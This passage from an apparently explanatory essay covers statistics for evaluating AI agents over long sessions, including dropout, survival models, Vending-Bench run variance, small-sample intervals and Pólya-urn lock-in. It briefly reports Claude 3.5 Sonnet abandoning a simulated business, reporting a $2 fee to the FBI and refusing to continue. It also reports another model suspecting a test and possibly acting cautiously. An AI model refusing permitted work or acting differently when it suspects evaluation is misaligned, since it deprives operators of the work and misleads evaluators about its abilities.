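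To follow the trend to turn 5, an evaluator should take the 40 conversations that reach it and compare their scores at all six turns. The smaller sample would make the scores less precise. GPT-5's margin of error at turn 0 would rise from 3.8 points with 238 conversations to about 9 with 40, although comparing each conversation with itself would recover some of the lost precision. The result would also apply only to long conversations, which the test set already overrepresents. A quarter of its conversations have at least five questions, compared with 7.6% of the 2,437 fully answered conversations from which the researchers drew it.

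The comparison between turns 0 and 2 doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same 238 conversations. All five models' scores fell, by 7 to 25 points, but the questions changed too. When Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors', GPT-5's score at turn 2 dropped from 59.0 to 50.0, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved significantly. They conclude that follow-up questions are harder. That probably explains part of the decline, but the doctors' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the models may also have imitated the doctors' brevity and left out points that the scoring required.

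### Why sessions stop

In live use, a session's length can depend on how well it is going. How much this matters depends on why people stop, as *Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes* explains for patients who leave a study. If sessions stop for unrelated reasons, such as a random time limit, those still running are a fair sample. If users leave after answers the evaluator has scored as wrong, a mixed model that includes those scores can correct for it. Dropout is informative when it depends on something the evaluator didn't observe, such as users being able to tell that the next answer will be useless.

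Informative dropout also biases the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which assumes that censored sessions would have failed at the same rate as the others. In the table of ten sessions, three ended early without a failure. Survival at turn 8 would be 20% if all three would have failed by then, and 50% if none would have. Reporting this range requires no assumption about why users left.

Narrowing the range requires assumptions. *Association between surgery with anesthesia and cognitive decline in older adults* lists three common approaches. Pattern-mixture models group sessions by when they stopped and analyse each group separately, selection models describe how the chance of stopping depends on the scores, and shared-parameter models let one random effect, much like a frailty, influence both the scores and the chance of stopping.

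Some turns are missing because the session had already ended. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* discusses a study of twins over 80, in which 27% of lung measurements were missing because people dropped out and 24% because they had died. Only those who dropped out still had a lung function to measure, so the paper estimates the average among people still alive at each visit. Similarly, an agent that finishes its task at turn 12 has no turn 20, so an evaluator should report accuracy at turn 20 among the sessions still running. Those sessions may consist mostly of difficult tasks. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, for example, sessions ended at the first correct answer, so only unsolved tasks continued.

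### Recovery and severity

Time to first failure ignores everything after the first failure. An agent that makes a small mistake at turn 2 and corrects it at turn 3 gets the same failure time as one that fails at turn 2 and never does anything useful again. This doesn't matter in the waiting task, because taking the reward ends the session. But in *ThReadMed-QA*, the answer after a wrong one was wrong again 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the model, so the next answer was usually at least partly right.

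To keep this information, an evaluator can continue scoring after the first failure and use a recurrent-event model, which estimates the hazard of each further failure. *Left-censored recurrent event analysis in epidemiological studies* adds a frailty term to such models to account for some individuals being more prone to repeated episodes than others. The evaluator can also analyse recovery separately, treating the number of turns until the next correct answer as a survival time.

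The severity of each error should be recorded separately. Munnangi and Savage give 0 points both to an answer that doesn't engage with the patient's question and to one that dangerously understates a problem's urgency. An evaluator who cares mainly about dangerous advice should count only that as the event and continue the session through lesser errors, because stopping at the first error of any kind would miss any dangerous ones that come later.

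## Long simulated businesses and runs that diverge

In a simulated business, one mistake in the first weeks can decide the result of the whole run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has models operate a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email and sets prices, and a second agent fills the machine and collects the cash. A run lasts 2,000 messages unless the agent goes bankrupt, and most runs use about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

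The model's input contains only the latest 30,000 tokens, though the agent can also save notes. Most early events affect later decisions through those notes and through the business's cash, stock and orders in transit. The whole run still has to count as one session, because no later decision starts from a clean state.

Each model had five runs. The table shows some of the results.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
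|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

These models are now old, but their runs still show how much results can vary. Sonnet had the highest average, yet it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. The human beat every model's worst run, but this comparison favors the human, who had only one run. If the human's run and a model's five runs came from the same distribution, the human would still beat the model's worst run with probability 5/6.

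### A delivery that had not arrived

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong over a delivery. Suppliers' emails give an expected arrival date, and models often tried to restock that morning, although the goods might come later in the day. Sonnet could have solved the problem by waiting. Instead, it declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to go on at message 391, though the run continued to message 1,076.

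Those last 685 messages add almost no information about how well Sonnet runs a business. In o3-mini's worst run, which also began with a misread delivery, the model later typed its tool calls as ordinary text, and none of them worked for about 1,300 messages. Scoring every message would count that one failure about 1,300 times. Daily profits can show when a run went wrong, but the final balance depends on all of them, so each run provides only one observation of the final balance.

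Some runs recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date of a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether runs fail because the context fills up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the 30,000-token window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.17. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but wouldn't have filled its window until day 111, the correlation is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full window causes failure, since a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day will tend to reach both events later.

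The averages for individual models are better evidence. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. A full window was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for sales to stop. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

### Current scores from three to six runs

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2*, which covers a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

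In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, with six runs each.

The leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra's score as $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5's as $11,182 ± $2,094. If the number after each ± is the standard deviation between runs, the difference of $4,333 is about four standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference between the models. If it is a standard error, the difference is 1.8 standard errors, which isn't significant with so few runs. Claude Opus 4.7, at $10,937, is indistinguishable from Opus 5 either way.

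Averaging more runs can't remove an influence that affects all of them. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were part of a test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. If the suspicion made it cautious, its average may underestimate what it would earn in a real business, even if Andon Labs repeats the test many times.

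Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AHABENCH*, include a similar year-long business with five runs per model. Each decision is a new request with the current state of the business and at most eight summaries of recent events, so early mistakes persist mainly through the stock and the cash. For runs with average profit $\bar p$ and standard deviation $s$, they compute a 95% interval from Student's $t$ distribution:

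$$\bar p\pm2.776\,\frac{s}{\sqrt5}$$

The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. GLM 5.1 had an average profit of $2,884, with an interval of $2,436 to $3,332. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same average, $2,834, but its interval was much wider, from $824 to $4,844.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 machines for 180 days and ran each model three times. It reports standard deviations without intervals. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan with a standard deviation of 34,000, and Kimi K3 averaged 92,000 with a standard deviation of 42,000. With three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises to 4.303, so Kimi K3's interval would run from −12,000 to 195,000 yuan, although all its runs ended above the starting capital of 40,000. GPT-6.1 Sol's interval, 225,000 to 394,000, lies above the 211,000 that a fixed set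 of stocking rules earned. All of these runs took place in one simulated world, so the intervals don't cover differences between worlds.

The $t$ interval also assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when some runs collapse. In a version of Cheng and colleagues' test without incidents such as machine faults, two of Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's five runs went bankrupt, losing $500 each. The average profit across all five was $495, far below the other three runs' average, which must have been about $1,158.

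Suppose an agent earns $10,000 in 80% of its runs and nothing in the others, for a true average of $8,000. In about a third of five-run tests, no run fails, and the nominal 95% confidence interval shrinks to a single point at $10,000. Across all five-run tests, the interval contains the true average only about 67% of the time. Five successful runs out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Evaluators with so few runs should publish every final balance and the number of failed runs.

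### The Pólya urn

Runs that start from the same state can end far apart even if nothing dramatic happens. The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that shows how this can occur. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

A red first draw raises the chance of red on the second draw from 1/2 to 2/3. To find where this leads, take $n$ draws of which $k$ are red. If all the red draws come first, the probability of the sequence is

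$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1}{k+2}\cdot\frac{2}{k+3}\cdots\frac{n-k}{n+1}=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

Any other order has the same numerators and denominators, only rearranged. There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ orders, so the probability of exactly $k$ red draws is

$$\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\cdot\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every number of red draws from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. As the urn fills up, one more ball hardly changes the mix, so each run settles on its own share of red. Across runs, that share is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

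A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12. A single draw, scored 1 for red and 0 for black, has a variance of 1/4, so the average of $m$ independent draws has a variance of $1/(4m)$, which equals 1/12 when $m=3$. An endless run therefore gives an estimate of the average over all runs that is as precise as one from the first draws of three new urns.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) leads to the same answer. Two draws from one urn are both red with probability $\frac12\cdot\frac23=\frac13$, so their covariance is $\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12}$ and their correlation is 1/3. Ten draws are therefore equivalent to 2.5 independent observations, and no number of draws can exceed the limit of 1/ICC, which is 3. The limit rises to 21 if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, because early draws then matter less.

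### Non-ergodicity and lock-in

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many runs. The Pólya urn is non-ergodic because the average over runs is 50% red, but a single run may settle at 20% or 80%. You can't detect this problem from one run. In an urn that has settled at 80%, the next 5,000 draws look like independent draws with a fixed probability, and Newey-West would give a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin is correct for that urn but far too small for the average over urns.

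The economist W. Brian Arthur described a stronger version in his 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two kinds of buyers prefer different technologies, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive in random order, and once one technology is far enough ahead, both kinds choose it. The market is then locked in, possibly to the worse technology. Sonnet's run after message 391 looks more like Arthur's market than like the urn, where either colour can always come up again.

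Peter Molenaar raised the problem for psychology in 2004, in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science*. Psychologists often compare many people and apply the results to changes within one person. Molenaar argued that this is justified only if the process is ergodic. The same mistake is possible with agents. An agent might earn more on average in runs where it checks its inventory often, yet within each run check most on bad days. Checking would then be associated with higher profit across runs but lower profit across the days of a single run.

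### Do conversations settle on a common level?

If all sessions eventually returned to the same level of quality, a long enough session would represent the others. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for such a level in three open-weight models. At each turn, they measured how far the model's next-word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's, given the same history. In one task, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while the user pushed for a conflicting style. In another, it played customers in customer-service conversations. The divergence, $D_t$, fluctuated but didn't keep growing, and reminders of the goal lowered its average by 6% to 12% in the customer-service task.

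For the rewriting task, they fitted the regression

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t+\text{noise}$$

and interpreted a negative $b$ as a force pulling the model back to an equilibrium at $-a/b$. For Llama-3.1-70B, $b$ was −1.05 and the equilibrium 14.8. But pure noise around a fixed average also gives $b=-1$, because the next value is unrelated to the current one, so a value that is high by chance is usually followed by a fall. Pure noise would also give an $R^2$ of 0.5, and the reported value is 0.494. These results show little dependence between turns and no clear sign of a restoring force. The printed rank correlations suggest that each regression used only the seven changes between eight turns.

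A stable average across conversations would not rule out lock-in. The average share of red across many Pólya urns stays at 50%, even though individual urns settle at different shares. The relevant evidence is how far apart separate conversations end up.

Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, observed something closer to lock-in. They had two older base models, not trained as assistants, respond to each other for 25 turns, each receiving only the other's latest text. Of 50 conversations, each with a different opening sentence, 35 fell into repetition. In one conversation, the models ended up producing a list of favorite local shops. Because each opening was used only once, we can't tell how much of the difference between conversations was due to chance.

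An attractor is a state that conversations tend to fall into and then stay near. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. They converted the final replies into numerical representations and concluded that every model had its own region of endpoints. When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy.

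Their main measure of separation is weak evidence for distinct regions. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two spreads and $d$ is the distance between the centres, the measure equals

$$\frac{W_A+W_B+d^2}{W_A}$$

Ko and Geiping count values above 1 as separation, but the measure is never below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. The values ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. A separate test that shuffled the models' labels did show more clustering by model than chance would produce, but the clustering score was only 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the regions overlap heavily.

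For five of the eight models in that analysis, debates on different topics were also further apart at the end than at the start. If all topics led to the same endpoint, the debates would have moved closer together. Ko and Geiping repeated only selected settings, three times each, so most of the data can't show whether two debates on the same topic would end in the same place.

Sessions are non-ergodic only if they have at least two lasting outcomes, and chance or the early turns determine which one a session reaches. An attractor alone isn't enough. If every conversation ends in the same loop, one long conversation represents the others well, even if the loop is useless.

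### Starting from different histories

An evaluator can test whether sessions approach a common level by starting many of them from different histories, such as 100 after a friendly exchange and 100 after a hostile one. All later user messages should come from the same random pool, so that differences between users don't keep the groups apart. The evaluator then compares the two groups' score distributions at increasing distances from the start. If the early history loses its influence, the distributions converge. Two groups of Pólya urns with different starting mixes would stay apart, because urns that start with two red balls and one black would average two thirds red forever, while urns with the reverse mix would average one third.

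Comparing averages can miss that half the sessions in each group ended well and half badly. Comparing full distributions can still miss lock-in. For example, suppose each ball drawn from an urn is put back with another of the same colour. Two groups of urns that all start with one ball of each colour have the same distribution at every draw, although each urn settles on its own share of each colour.

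The evaluator therefore also has to follow individual sessions, for example by correlating each session's average over turns 101 to 200 with its average over turns 901 to 1,000. If all sessions vary around the same level, this correlation approaches zero as the blocks move further apart. For the Pólya urn, it stays at 0.98 however far apart the blocks are. The sessions need the same mix of tasks, because lasting differences in difficulty would also keep the correlation high.

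With 100 sessions in each group and an accuracy of about 70%, the difference at a single turn has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a difference of 10 points. If the groups still differ at turn 1,000, they might converge by turn 10,000, so the test can only show whether the history stops mattering within the session length the evaluator cares about.

### Branching from a saved state

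To find out when the outcome of a run becomes settled, an evaluator can save its state at several points and continue it several times from each. Let $S_t$ be the state at turn $t$ and $Y$ the final score. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[Y\mid S_t]\right)+\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid S_t)\right]$$

The first part comes from differences that already exist at turn $t$, and the second from what happens afterwards. For instance, the evaluator could save 20 runs at day 30 and continue each five times. The intraclass correlation of the 100 final balances, with the saved state as the cluster, estimates the share of the variance already settled by day 30. If the evaluator repeated this at day 60, a much larger share would show that the runs usually diverge between those two days.

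In an endless run of the Pólya urn, the first $n$ draws account for $n/(n+2)$ of the variance in the long-run share. The first two draws account for half, the first eight for 80% and the first 18 for 90%.

Branching can also separate state dependence from fixed differences between sessions, which recorded outcomes alone can't. If urns had fixed shares of red, evenly spread from 0 to 1, every sequence of draws would have the same probability as in the Pólya urn. But copies of one such urn would all give the same long-run share, while copies of a new Pólya urn would end up with different ones. Similarly, continuations from the start of a session show how much of the spread comes from chance during the session and how much from differences in starting conditions.

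As with edited histories, the saved state has to include the environment as well as the context. Cheng and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind for their vending business, though they haven't run it. Two agents would start with the same inventory, cash and orders and face the same random demand, but only one would receive a rule about which products fit the machine. The difference in their later profits would measure the rule's value.

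To find the turning point in a single failed run, the evaluator can continue the run ten times from its midpoint. If most continuations fail, the decisive event probably came earlier, and if most succeed, it probably came later. Repeating this about 11 times, each time at the middle of the remaining stretch, would narrow 2,000 messages down to one. However, ten continuations can't detect small changes in risk, and the search can identify the wrong message if the run partly recovered before failing again. In Sonnet's case, the evaluator could branch on the morning of the expected delivery and add a note to half of the continuations that goods may arrive later in the day. Estimating how often a late delivery causes Sonnet to fail would still require many new runs from the beginning.
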